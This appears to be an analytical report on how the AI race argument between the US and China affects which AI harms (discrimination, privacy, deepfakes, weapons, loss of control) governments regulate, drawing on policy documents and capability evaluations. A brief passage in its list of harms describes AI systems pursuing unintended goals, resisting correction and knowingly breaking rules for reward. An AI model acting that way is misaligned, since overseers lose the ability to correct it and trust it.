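# How the AI race argument affects which AI harms governments regulate

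## What is the AI race argument, and which harms could it affect?

The AI race argument is the claim that a country must limit its rules on artificial intelligence (AI) because a rival, usually China or the United States, will otherwise take the lead. Politicians, companies and lobbyists have used it since about 2017 against many kinds of rules, from privacy law to safety tests. In 2025, the Republican US senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style regulation. Politicians in both major US parties make the argument. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Cruz's line along with similar ones from a Democratic leader, two cabinet-level officials and several lobbyists.

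Some critics suspect that the race argument weakens rules against consumer harms but leaves some security measures intact. This view can be called the selectivity claim. Consumer harms are those that AI products and decisions cause ordinary people now, such as discrimination or fraud. Security measures are rules and programmes against threats to the state or to public safety. A minister can call an audit of hiring software inessential while a rival is catching up, but it is much harder to say that about a safeguard against biological weapons.

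A speech that mentions China counts as the race argument only if the speaker concludes that some rule should be removed, weakened or delayed. Someone can believe in the race without making that argument. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre think the United States is racing China and could lose, but in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* they call for more government involvement, through strict export controls, better security at AI laboratories and talks with Beijing on safety.

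### Three races under one name

People who talk about the AI race usually treat three contests as one. In the military contest, armed forces compete to use AI sooner and better than their opponents. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered AI into a variety of military systems, arguing that "speed wins". The economic contest is over who sells and uses the technology most widely. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, said winning it would mean a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, software and standards. The third contest is to build the most capable model, and its imagined endpoint is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks.

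Only the contest over models looks much like a race. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a country races to AGI if the goal of getting there first mainly drives its AI policy. The supposed prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance. They point out that a race needs a clearly defined goal, and that nobody speaks of a GDP race.

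Official documents tend not to separate the three. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, describes a "race to achieve global dominance" and promises the winner both prosperity and national security. Kahl and Mitre instead count five races. They split the economic contest into adoption at home and the supply of infrastructure abroad, and they add a "race to the bottom" in which both countries cut corners on safety. The two countries may also be pursuing different goals. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, finds that American firms are focused on AGI, while Chinese developers compete mostly on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products such as cars and robots.

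Separating the contests matters because a rule can slow only the contest it affects. An annual bias audit of hiring software adds a cost for the firms that sell and use it, which is a small burden in the economic contest and none in the other two. A compulsory safety test before the release of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) directly affects the contest over models. So if governments applied the race argument consistently, they would oppose the safety test first and mostly leave the audit alone. The selectivity claim predicts roughly the reverse. If it is right, something besides the race argument must explain which rules governments oppose.

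### How the language spread

Journalists were writing about AI as a contest before Washington began to worry about China's plans. *Mainframes*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), searched more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, published between 2012 and 2019, for a "competition" frame. It counted any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, whether armies or companies. It also sorted each use of the frame by whether it was meant to motivate a change, explain the state of the world, or criticise the frame itself. Explanation was the most common purpose. The frame's share of AI articles peaked in 2015, although the number of articles containing it kept growing. In the United States, the people who used it to motivate a change came most often from the technology sector, the Senate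 and the Department of Defense. This use is closest to the race argument, but the category also includes other demands, such as a call for a bigger military budget.

A larger follow-up, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI in American news sources from 2012 to 2020. The competition frame occurred 1,702 times, far more often than the three others it tracked (killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush), but in 2020 it appeared in only 1.3 percent of articles about AI. The study searched for terms such as "arms race" within twenty characters of a mention of AI. This method would count a story about Google's rivalry with Amazon, and it could miss an editorial that argued that privacy law helps Beijing without using the search terms. The counts show that the frame was in use but fairly rare, and they don't measure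 its effect on legislators.

The version with China as the rival dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That November, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (published in 2018), one of the early warnings about describing AI development as a race. They treated talk of a race and an actual race as separate sources of risk. Either could encourage developers and governments to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would favour cooperation.

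Companies soon began using the race argument to oppose regulation. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate that restrictions on facial recognition could leave American firms behind Chinese ones. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms, traced the same reasoning through campaigns against antitrust bills in 2021 and a federal privacy bill in 2022, none of which had much to do with weapons or AGI.

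Under President Biden, the race led mostly to restrictions, above all the October 2022 export controls on advanced chips for China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history by a co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh's that is openly hostile to the race narrative, connects those controls to a belief among officials that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently. In 2024, a congressional advisory commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. That year, opponents also used the race argument against California's SB 1047, a safety bill that would have required developers to test powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill.

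President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and Sacks took R1 as proof that Trump had been right to revoke the order. The Action Plan followed six months later. By September 2026 the president had reduced his version of the argument to a slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the slogan as a sign of how settled the idea has become.

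### Eight harms

American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150, and the press calls all of them "AI legislation". LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, sorts the harms that such bills address into six groups. These groups are a little too coarse to test the selectivity claim. One includes both sexual deepfakes and election deepfakes, and another includes both scam emails and biological weapons, though a government might well protect people from one harm in a group and not the other. A finer list has eight entries and leaves out job losses, which LawAI includes, because so few laws address them yet.

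1. Discrimination. Judges across the United States have for years consulted COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk for sentencing, despite concerns about racial and gender bias. Algorithmic discrimination means worse treatment or results of this kind for a legally protected group, caused by an automated decision.
2. Privacy. The facial recognition company Clearview AI scraped billions of images from platforms such as Facebook to build its database. A lawsuit over the practice ended in a $50 million settlement.
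3. Harm to children. Plaintiffs have sued chatbot companies, alleging that their products contributed to teenagers' suicides and discouraged users from turning to parents or professionals.
4. Sexual deepfakes. A student runs a classmate's photograph through an app that returns a fake nude, and then posts it.
5. Fraud. A criminal has a language model write thousands of emails that pose as messages from a bank, each one fitted to its recipient.
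6. False or political content. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news report in the style of the national broadcaster showed the front-runner, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing, as Disconnect's *Generative AI is a societal disaster* recounts.
7. Weapons and cyber misuse. Someone with little training uses a model to plan the production of a pathogen, or to find a flaw in the software that runs a power station.
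8. Loss of control over advanced AI. A system pursues goals that its makers did not intend and resists correction. The extreme case is hypothetical, but Rendall and colleagues point to existing systems that knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward, and cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face.

Separating the first six harms, as "near-term", from the last two, as "security", is useful, but the categories overlap. A cyberattack on a hospital endangers public safety, but it also exposes patients' records, which fraudsters can use, and it is a near-term risk too. LawAI classes personalised scam emails as a security threat, although the victim may be a pensioner who loses her savings. A police facial recognition search can be both a security measure for the officer and a privacy harm to the person in the photograph.

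Someone who classifies rules by harm after seeing which ones survived can make the selectivity claim appear true by labeling every surviving rule as a security rule. It is safer to record the harm each rule names, add a second harm where one clearly applies, and then check whether the pattern still holds after moving the doubtful cases to the other category.

### What can happen to a rule

A government with a deregulatory agenda, meaning a programme to remove, postpone or block rules on AI, can keep a given rule as binding, make it voluntary, postpone it or drop it. It may also add new rules while the programme is under way. In the United States, Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and then delayed it until at least June 2026. When Trump repealed Biden's order, he dropped its reporting duties for developers of advanced AI. California and New York each added a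 law on frontier models in late 2025.

A rule is binding if ignoring it can lead to a legal penalty, such as a fine, a court order or a damages award. Guidance, pledges and technical standards are voluntary if a firm may decline to follow them. The distinction is not always clear. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework or face civil penalties, but each developer writes its own, so the requirement to have a framework is more binding than the framework's contents.

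To see how the coding works, suppose a country has a Fair Hiring Act. The act covers employers who screen job applicants with software, and breaching any of its duties carries a fine. A new government announces that the country is losing the AI race and amends the act.

| Provision | Harm | What the government did | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell applicants that software screened them | Discrimination | Left it alone | Kept as binding |
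| Test the software for bias every year | Discrimination | Moved it into official guidance | Made voluntary |
| Publish the test results | Discrimination | Put the start back two years | Postponed |
| Delete applicants' data after six months | Privacy | Repealed it | Dropped |
| Protect the software from hackers | Cyber misuse, privacy | Wrote it into the act | Newly added |

Each provision of the act has to be coded separately. Coding the act as a single item would mark it "kept", because it is still law, and would miss nearly everything that happened to it. "Postponed" is a temporary code, because a delayed duty may still take effect or may be delayed again until a later government drops it.

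The table records what the government did but not why, so the reasons officials gave need a separate note. It also has no row for bills that never became law, such as SB 1047, which is among the clearest cases of campaigners using the race argument. Counting only what happened to existing rules will therefore miss whatever the argument prevented.

### Two forms of the selectivity claim

The strong form of the claim is that the race argument weakens every protection against consumer harm and leaves security measures alone. A government that makes the race argument but still keeps or adds a binding consumer protection would refute this claim, and so would one that cites the race when it drops a security measure. There is already a possible example of each. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove sexual deepfakes once someone reports them, in the same year that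 the White House published its Action Plan. The Biden order whose repeal Sacks welcomed had required reporting on large computing clusters, which is a security measure by any ordinary reading.

The weaker form says that only some consumer protections suffer, and that they suffer more than security measures that burden companies about as much. This is more plausible but harder to test, because almost any record would fit it unless its defenders name the vulnerable protections beforehand. They most often name protections against discrimination. That version of the claim would be in doubt if rules on discrimination fared no worse than rules on weapons or cyber misuse under the same government. It would also be in doubt if security measures survived mainly as voluntary promises while the surviving consumer rules stayed binding, since it would then be hard to say that security had been spared.

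Both forms also claim that the race argument causes the lopsided pattern, which the pattern alone cannot establish. A rule against algorithmic discrimination may be dropped because employers dislike the expense or because the governing party objects to anti-discrimination law in general, even if the press release mentions China. If the same rules were dropped in countries where hardly anyone talks about a race, or if the campaign against them began before that talk did, this would be evidence against the race argument as the cause. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* describes a similar imbalance, in which governments draft templates for hypothetical future systems while labour protections and limits on surveillance fall behind, and blames the rhetoric of existential risk. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, blames the arms-race story for holding back regulation in general.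 Political scientists also have theories of securitisation (the treatment of an issue as a threat to survival, which justifies exceptional measures and cuts debate short) that could explain the same pattern with or without a rival. Cases where these explanations predict different outcomes for the same rule can help tell them apart. For example, fear of catastrophe would protect a safety test for frontier models, while fear of losing the race would put it at risk.

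## How does the race argument work as a case against regulation, and is it sound?

People who make the race argument seldom state it in full. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, does so in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* in order to reject it. In his reconstruction, each month a country gains in AI development does more for its national security than any oversight could, so it should "win first, tidy up later". That strategy makes sense only if three premises are true.

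1. The lead lasts. A burst of speed now gives a country an advantage that its rivals can't quickly erase.
2. Rules slow developers. Licences, safety tests and disclosure duties cost enough time or money to matter in the race.
3. Speed adds more to security than oversight does. The benefits of being first exceed the dangers of hasty, lightly supervised deployment.

The argument works against a particular rule only if all three premises hold for that rule. Someone can accept them for a licence to train large models and reject them for a ban on fake nudes, so the argument could weaken some protections without affecting others.

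### Who made the argument in 2025

Many of the best-known statements of the race argument date from the first half of 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" just as it was taking off. He also warned that authoritarian regimes had used AI to strengthen their armies, capture foreign data and create propaganda, and cautioned America's European allies against partnering with them. Vance described data theft and propaganda as acts of hostile governments, although they are also consumer harms.

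In March, companies answered a White House request for advice on the AI Action Plan. Abiri quotes four of the submissions:

- OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It complained that state laws could impose "burdensome compliance requirements" and that a patchwork of them would undermine American leadership. In their place it proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government.
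- Google asked for "federal pre-emption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models", meaning a federal law that would override them. It thought policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI.
- Anthropic wanted the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment", and warned that a shortage of energy could push developers overseas. But it also asked federal agencies to build up their ability to assess powerful models, which is a security measure.
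- Amazon said "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve the country's economic and security interests.

The passages Abiri quotes describe dangers from foreign powers and security threats from the models themselves, but not discrimination, fraud or harm to children. This is weak evidence of what the companies thought about those harms, because Abiri chose the passages to show how they use the language of national security. The scope of the companies' requests is better evidence. Google limited its request to laws that affect frontier models, but OpenAI objected to the whole patchwork of state laws, which includes most of the American AI law that protects consumers because Congress has passed so little.

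Ted Cruz made the same case in May, at a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He said America "has to beat China in the AI race", and the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, agreed that "we want to win against China". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". In 2023 he had told Congress that regulation was essential. Fifteen months after that testimony, according to a 2025 analysis by the AI Now Institute, he was lobbying against a minor safety provision.

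### Does a lead last?

Defenders of the first premise give several reasons for it. Frontier models need data centres that cost billions of dollars, which few competitors can afford. Export controls keep the best chips out of China. Customers who have built their work around one company's models find it expensive to switch. Some strategists add that these advantages compound, so whoever leads first becomes impossible to catch.

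Abiri replies with Chatbot Arena figures from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. On that site, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The best American model led the best Chinese model by 9.3 percent in January 2024 and by 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and, in 2024, attracted $109 billion in private AI investment, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

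He gives several reasons why the spending didn't lengthen the lead. The price of running a model of a given quality fell about 280-fold in two years. Developers released roughly two-thirds of 2023's foundation models openly, so anyone could study and adapt them. Researchers also change employers often and take their know-how with them.

These figures are now old. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the American lead on the Arena at 2.7 percent in March 2026. It also gives a lower figure for February 2025, 0.4 percent, so by this measure the lead grew over the next thirteen months.

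The percentages mean very little because Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters and the zero point is arbitrary. In March 2026 the gap was 39 points (1,503 to 1,464), which under the standard chess formula means that voters prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. If the Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, that prediction would stay the same, but the percentage gap would fall from 2.7 to 1.6 percent. Stanford HAI also reports doubts about the rankings, because a good score may partly reflect how well a company has adapted its model to the site.

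Other percentages in the news have the same weakness. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence for a gap of 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent by October. Readers can't safely compare these numbers with each other or with the Arena's, though both articles describe a shrinking gap.

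Measuring the lead in time is more useful. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The tests DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and some of them were not public.

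Then, in July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, but Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) overstated the change when it declared the "commanding lead" gone. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the American centre and its British counterpart found the model well below the best American systems at hacking. A reasonable estimate for 2026 is an American lead of four to eight months on broad tests and almost none on some particular tasks.

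Whether the first premise is false depends on what "lasts" means. Any one American model loses its advantage within a year, as Abiri says. But a country can stay seven months ahead for a long time if it keeps releasing better models, and on Epoch AI's index every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Defenders of the race argument can fairly call this a lasting lead. It is harder for them to show that the lead depends on deregulation, because it existed both while Biden's executive order on AI was in force and after Trump repealed it.

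Washington can also defend its lead without repealing any rules. One way is to limit distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one, which accounts for part of China's progress. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that describes increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this. Another way is to limit access to chips. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Abiri doubts that export controls do much, since DeepSeek built a strong model with restricted chips, but Moonshot's forecast suggests that they can at least cause delay.

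Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that Anthropic urged tighter export controls in July 2026 because Chinese rivals were catching up through unauthorised distillation. Anthropic was using the race argument's first premise to call for more rules.

All these measurements describe the gap at America's current speed. The race argument depends on how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and similar routes. If the second part is large, a month's delay in America would also delay China somewhat, and the lead would shrink by less than a month, though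 nobody has a good estimate of how much less.

### Do rules slow developers?

The case for the second premise is partly common sense. Compliance takes money that companies could spend on research, and start-ups have less to spare. Approval processes take time. Companies can also move, or say they will. In a 2025 consultation on copyright, OpenAI told the British government that developers choose where to train models partly by "ease of compliance". In a survey by the industry group Tech Nation, 43 percent of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, though access to American capital also gave them a reason to move.

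Abiri answers that well-designed rules often help innovation, but his evidence varies in quality. IBM reports a 58 percent cut in the time needed to clear outside data for use after it adopted common standards for recording where data comes from. These were industry standards that no regulator had imposed. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision, and this reduced the average time to authorisation by 40 percent. In the United States, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and companies began to pay fees towards it. The last two examples show that a good regulator is faster than a bad one, but not that an approval process is faster than none. Even the shorter drug review takes longer than America's average lead over China in AI.

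He also cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main thing that would help their market grow. He offers this as early evidence about AI regulation, but their market was digital assets.

His evidence from environmental law is stronger. A meta-analysis of 58 studies found that strict but flexible regulation typically raises productivity. He also relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's technology gap mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets, and much less to its digital laws. In a game-theoretic model of AI policy in five jurisdictions, strict regulation was optimal when foreign competition was intense. That result depends heavily on the model's assumptions, but it shows that the case for fewer rules doesn't follow logically from more competition.

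Abiri admits that bad rules can be very costly. The Dodd-Frank Act, America's main banking law after the 2008 crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs, and small banks suffered most.

The second premise also requires the rival to be free of similar rules. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, although David Sacks said that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and that it obviously would not. The Chinese search company Baidu held back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while regulators completed a compulsory security assessment. Abiri rightly uses this delay to show that China is no "wild west". But the delay, which is nearly as long as the entire American lead, is also the best evidence in his article that rules slow developers.

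Later Chinese models often cleared the process within weeks, once companies knew what paperwork to file. So the second premise is true of some rules, especially new ones that require approval before release, but false of many others.

### Does speed make a country safer?

International relations theorists have long argued that a large enough advantage keeps the peace, because the weaker side would be foolish to fight. Applied to AI, the argument is that the leading country can deter attacks and protect its own systems. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a version of this case to Congress in 2023. He warned of grave threats from AI to national security within two to three years, but argued that a pause in American development would only "hand over its power" to adversaries.

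Abiri takes his timetable of risks from the same testimony. His near-term worries are disinformation and hacking. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved the stock market, and the US Justice Department has described a Russian operation that used a language model to run fictitious accounts. He proposes labels that record where an image came from, duties on platforms to disclose how they promote content, and liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. Companies have voluntarily promised some of these measures, with patchy results. His medium-term worry is biological weapons, since models can supply protocols and help untrained people fix problems. His long-term fear is that competition will push companies to deploy systems nobody can control.

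A defender of the race argument can reply that American rules bind only Americans. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3 with open weights, so that anyone could download and modify it. UK AISI and CAISI found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. The defender can argue that a safety test in California protects nobody if dangerous models are freely available from China.

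The freely available models are less dangerous than the American ones, which weakens this reply. In the same assessment, the most capable US models took full control of the target software in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American systems reached step 28.5. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute found that recent open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

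Oversight of American models therefore provides about half a year before similar abilities are available to everyone. That is short, but owners of vulnerable software can use the time to make repairs. Supporters of the race argument want governments to protect a lead of about the same length, so anyone who thinks that lead is very valuable can't easily dismiss a safety benefit that lasts as long.

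Abiri also raises the problem that if the United States drops a safeguard to gain speed and China does the same, neither gains on the other and both are less safe. Defenders of the race argument can reply that this is a reason for a treaty, not for one side to hold back alone. They have a point, but the two governments have made little progress towards a treaty. By Abiri's count, the declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park contained one binding commitment, which was to meet again.

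The third premise therefore fails as a general claim, because nobody has shown that an extra month of speed is worth more than any possible reduction in risk. It may still hold for a particular regulation that causes long delays and prevents little harm.

### Is there a race at all?

All three premises assume a rival who is trying to win. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 manuscript that Abiri cites, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh questions whether China is racing to build AGI. If it isn't, American caution doesn't give it a decisive advantage. He describes China's 2023 rules on generative AI as "quite heavy-handed" and notes that analysts in China feared they would slow Chinese firms more than Western ones. A government in a desperate race would be unlikely to take that risk.

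China's leaders do talk about competition. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a strategic technology and that China must master advanced chips and basic software. A computer scientist wrote in the Communist Party's newspaper that AI was a "strategic commanding height" in the rivalry between major powers. These statements are evidence of a contest over industry and technological independence, which is different from a race to AGI. The strong Chinese models of 2026 show that Chinese companies can compete near the frontier, but not what the government wants from them.

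Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection most weakens the case for dropping safety rules so that America can reach AGI first. It has little effect on the argument of a senator who only wants American companies to sell more software than Chinese ones, but that argument is already weaker because losing some sales does not threaten national survival.

### Why some rules are more exposed than others

The second premise applies much better to a safety test than to a law against sexual deepfakes. Such a law punishes people who make or share the images, and may require platforms to remove them, but it has almost no effect on how fast anyone trains a frontier model.

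The third premise also distinguishes between rules, though less obviously. Suppose a rule delays the leading developers by *d* months, each of those months is worth *v* to national security, and the rule removes a security risk of size *r*. According to the race argument, the government should drop the rule if *v* × *d* exceeds *r*. Nobody can estimate *v* or *r* reliably, but rough guesses are enough to show the pattern.

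| Rule | Delay to leading developers (*d*) | Security risk removed (*r*) | What the argument implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on sexual deepfakes | Almost none | Almost none | No reason to drop it |
| Yearly bias audit of hiring software | Slight, and mostly for other firms | None | Drop it if it causes any delay |
| Limits on personal data in training | Possibly months | Small | Probably drop it |
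| Safety test before release | Weeks or months | Possibly large | Depends on the estimates |
| Protection of models against theft | Slight | Large | Keep it |

This calculation leaves out the job applicant whom a bias audit protects and the patient whose records end up in a training set. A safety test causes more delay than the audit, but it has a security benefit to weigh against that delay. The audit has no security benefit, so even a trivial delay can be enough to reject it. The argument is selective because it counts only security as a benefit. A government that also gave weight to fair hiring might keep the audit even if it accepted that the race was real.

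Abiri's critique shares this limitation. He deliberately judges the argument on its own terms by asking whether deregulation makes a country more secure. He can therefore make a strong case for testing AI systems for biological weapons risks and for labeling fake images, but he has little argument for hiring audits.

People can use the race argument against rules that cause little delay by adding either of two further steps. One is OpenAI's complaint about a patchwork of state laws. A single state's audit law is a minor expense, but a company can say that fifty different sets of rules would slow it down, and ask Congress to override them all, including the harmless ones. The other is to treat the large technology companies as national assets, so that any cost to them counts as a loss for the country.

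The antitrust campaigns that the AI Now Institute traced show the second step clearly. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 appearance in Congress included a prepared answer on breaking up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper on the supposed security risks of several antitrust bills. The association argued that a bill to help users switch between services could force American companies to share data with foreign ones, and that limits on mergers would not apply to foreign rivals. A group of former defence and intelligence officials then made a similar case in a letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that were linked to or funded by the big technology firms.

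The Biden administration rejected the campaign's reasoning and said in a 2021 order that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. Meanwhile, China was bringing antitrust cases against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent. The argument hasn't always worked on Republicans either, since the second Trump administration continued the cases it inherited against Google and Meta.

Some opponents of new AI laws have a better defence, which doesn't depend on China. They say existing law already covers most consumer harm. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks civil rights law whether a manager or a program made the choice, and fraud is a crime even if a program wrote the email. A new AI law would then add paperwork without protecting anyone who isn't already protected. If this is right, little is lost by dropping such a law, and the selective pattern is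 less troubling than it looks. It would also explain why people care more about new laws on weapons and loss of control, which existing law covers less well.

The point is largely correct for fraud. It is weaker for discrimination, because rejected applicants often don't know that software screened them, and without an audit they have little evidence to take to court. Existing laws also need people to enforce them. The AI Now Institute reports that the Trump administration cut the federal workforce in 2025, including key staff who enforced existing laws against dominant companies, and fired Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles many consumer cases.

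The defence is least convincing for privacy. In 2022, Congress was considering a bill to create the first general federal privacy law in the United States. A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce objected that it could make American companies less competitive while the country was "in a global race with China to lead the world in AI". The AI Now Institute answers that China has its own growing body of data protection law, however well or badly officials enforce it. There was also a security case for the bill. During the debate over banning the Chinese-owned app TikTok, critics pointed out that Beijing could legally buy much the same information about Americans from data brokers.

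## What do counts of policy documents show about the harms governments attend to?

Under the race argument, only security counts as a benefit, so we would expect a government that accepted it to write much more about attacks and weapons than about discrimination or fraud. The largest count of American documents partly fits that prediction. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI and found that 49 percent mention attacks on AI systems, while only 13 percent mention unfair discrimination. But the documents that mention discrimination are about twice as likely to cover it in detail as the documents that mention attacks are to cover attacks in detail.

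### How the count works

All 684 documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, bills, orders and standards that CSET runs. It includes only texts that "directly and substantively" address AI, according to *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024). It excludes the Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, but would include official guidance on how the act applies to a biased algorithm. It also splits large laws into pieces, so a single defence act can supply many documents.

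Hung and colleagues kept the federal documents whose last major activity, such as a proposal or a vote, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had already scored each document from 1 to 3 on each of 24 risks and 14 sectors of the economy for a joint project of CSET and the MIT AI Risk Initiative. A 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk or sector, a 2 means it mentions it in no more than a few sentences, without specific measures, and a 3 means it explicitly sets out measures, usually in a paragraph or more.

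These scores produce two measures. Breadth is the share of the 684 documents that mention a risk, and depth is the share of those documents that received a 3 for it. Discrimination received fifty 2s and thirty-seven 3s, so its breadth is 87/684, or 13 percent, and its depth is 37/87, or 42.5 percent.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents that treat it in detail | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
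| Attacks on AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 | 26.1% |
| Fraud and scams | 160 | 23% | 62 | 38.8% |
| Weapons and cyber misuse | 112 | 16% | 48 | 42.9% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 | 42.5% |
| Toxic content | 38 | 6% | 17 | 44.7% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 | 26.3% |

### Breadth and depth point different ways

Almost four times as many documents mention attacks on AI systems as mention discrimination, and about twice as many cover attacks in detail (73 to 37). Hung and colleagues count unequal performance across groups, such as a face scanner that works badly on dark skin, as a separate risk, which 84 documents mention. Adding these to the 87 that mention discrimination gives at most 171 documents, since some may mention both, and that is about half the number that mention attacks.

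The high depth figure for discrimination doesn't show that officials care about it more. Many drafters probably ask for an AI system to be "secure" in half a sentence, which adds a mention of security and lowers its average depth. Discrimination is less of a stock phrase, so a document that mentions it is more likely to be about it.

Attacks on AI systems are also a poor stand-in for security measures as a whole. The category includes hackers exploiting weaknesses in AI software or hardware, but also breaches of personal data, which are a consumer harm. Weapons and cyber misuse is a much closer match to what governments spare under the selectivity claim. Documents cover it only slightly more often than discrimination (16 percent against 13 percent) and in almost the same depth. They cover loss of control, the other risk that people usually class as security, less often and in less depth than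 discrimination.

The counts support the selectivity claim only if attacks on AI systems are classed as security harms. Classing them as consumer harms removes most of the tilt toward security. Scams and privacy also each appear in more documents than weapons do, which is hard to reconcile with a general neglect of consumers.

The figures for scams and weapons may be swapped, because an appendix to the study prints the definition of each under the other's name. If the definitions are right and the names are wrong, 160 documents cover weapons and cyber misuse, 62 of them in detail, and 112 cover scams, 48 of them in detail. Weapons would then lead discrimination more clearly in breadth, by 23 percent to 13, but fall slightly behind it in depth.

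The categories also don't separate out some of the harms that matter most for testing the claim. The definition of scams includes humiliating sexual images, so a bill on sexual deepfakes falls in the same category as one on fake bank emails. Toxic content ranges from profanity to child sexual abuse material, and harm to children has no category of its own.

The documents favour security much more strongly when they are counted by sector. National security appears in 415 documents (61 percent), and 282 of those (68 percent) discuss it in detail. Finance appears in 93 (14 percent), and 36 of those (39 percent) discuss it in detail. Hung and colleagues compared these figures with a survey of 272 experts, whose median rating of finance was "extremely vulnerable" for 17 of the 24 risks. Finance had the widest gap between the experts' ratings and the attention it received in the documents.

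But a document about national security does not necessarily protect anyone from harm. One section of the defence act for 2024 orders a pilot scheme that uses AI to plan in-flight refuelling. This is evidence that Congress wants the armed forces to use AI, but not that it has accepted a restriction on developers for the sake of security.

### What the totals mix together

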